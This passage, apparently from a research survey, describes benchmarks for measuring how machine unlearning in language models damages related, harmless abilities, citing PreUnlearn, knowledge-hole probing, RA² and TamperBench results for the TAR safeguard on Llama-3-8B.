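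Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this damage directly. *PreUnlearn* (2026) scores held-out passages on related subjects separately from the forget set. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) has a language model write harmless questions that share words or ideas with the forget set. If the forget set explains how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, the questions might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking or safe uses of either chemical. The unlearned model has to answer in its own words, because four-option multiple-choice questions can overstate how much ability remains.

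After unlearning, a model may also fail a question it could otherwise answer if the prompt mentions a forbidden subject. *RA²* (2026) tests this by placing a hazardous WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scoring only the answer to the ordinary one. The hazardous question doesn't change the correct answer, so a lower score shows that unlearning has made the model unreliable on such prompts, which a standard MMLU test would not detect.

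The test format can exaggerate a loss too. *TamperBench* (2026) tested the published Llama-3-8B model protected by TAR, the safeguard that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. The model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while models with most other defences scored at least 40%. A different evaluation raised the TAR model's score to 24%, so the way the test was run explains some of the apparent damage, but the score was still at least 16 points below those of most other defended models.
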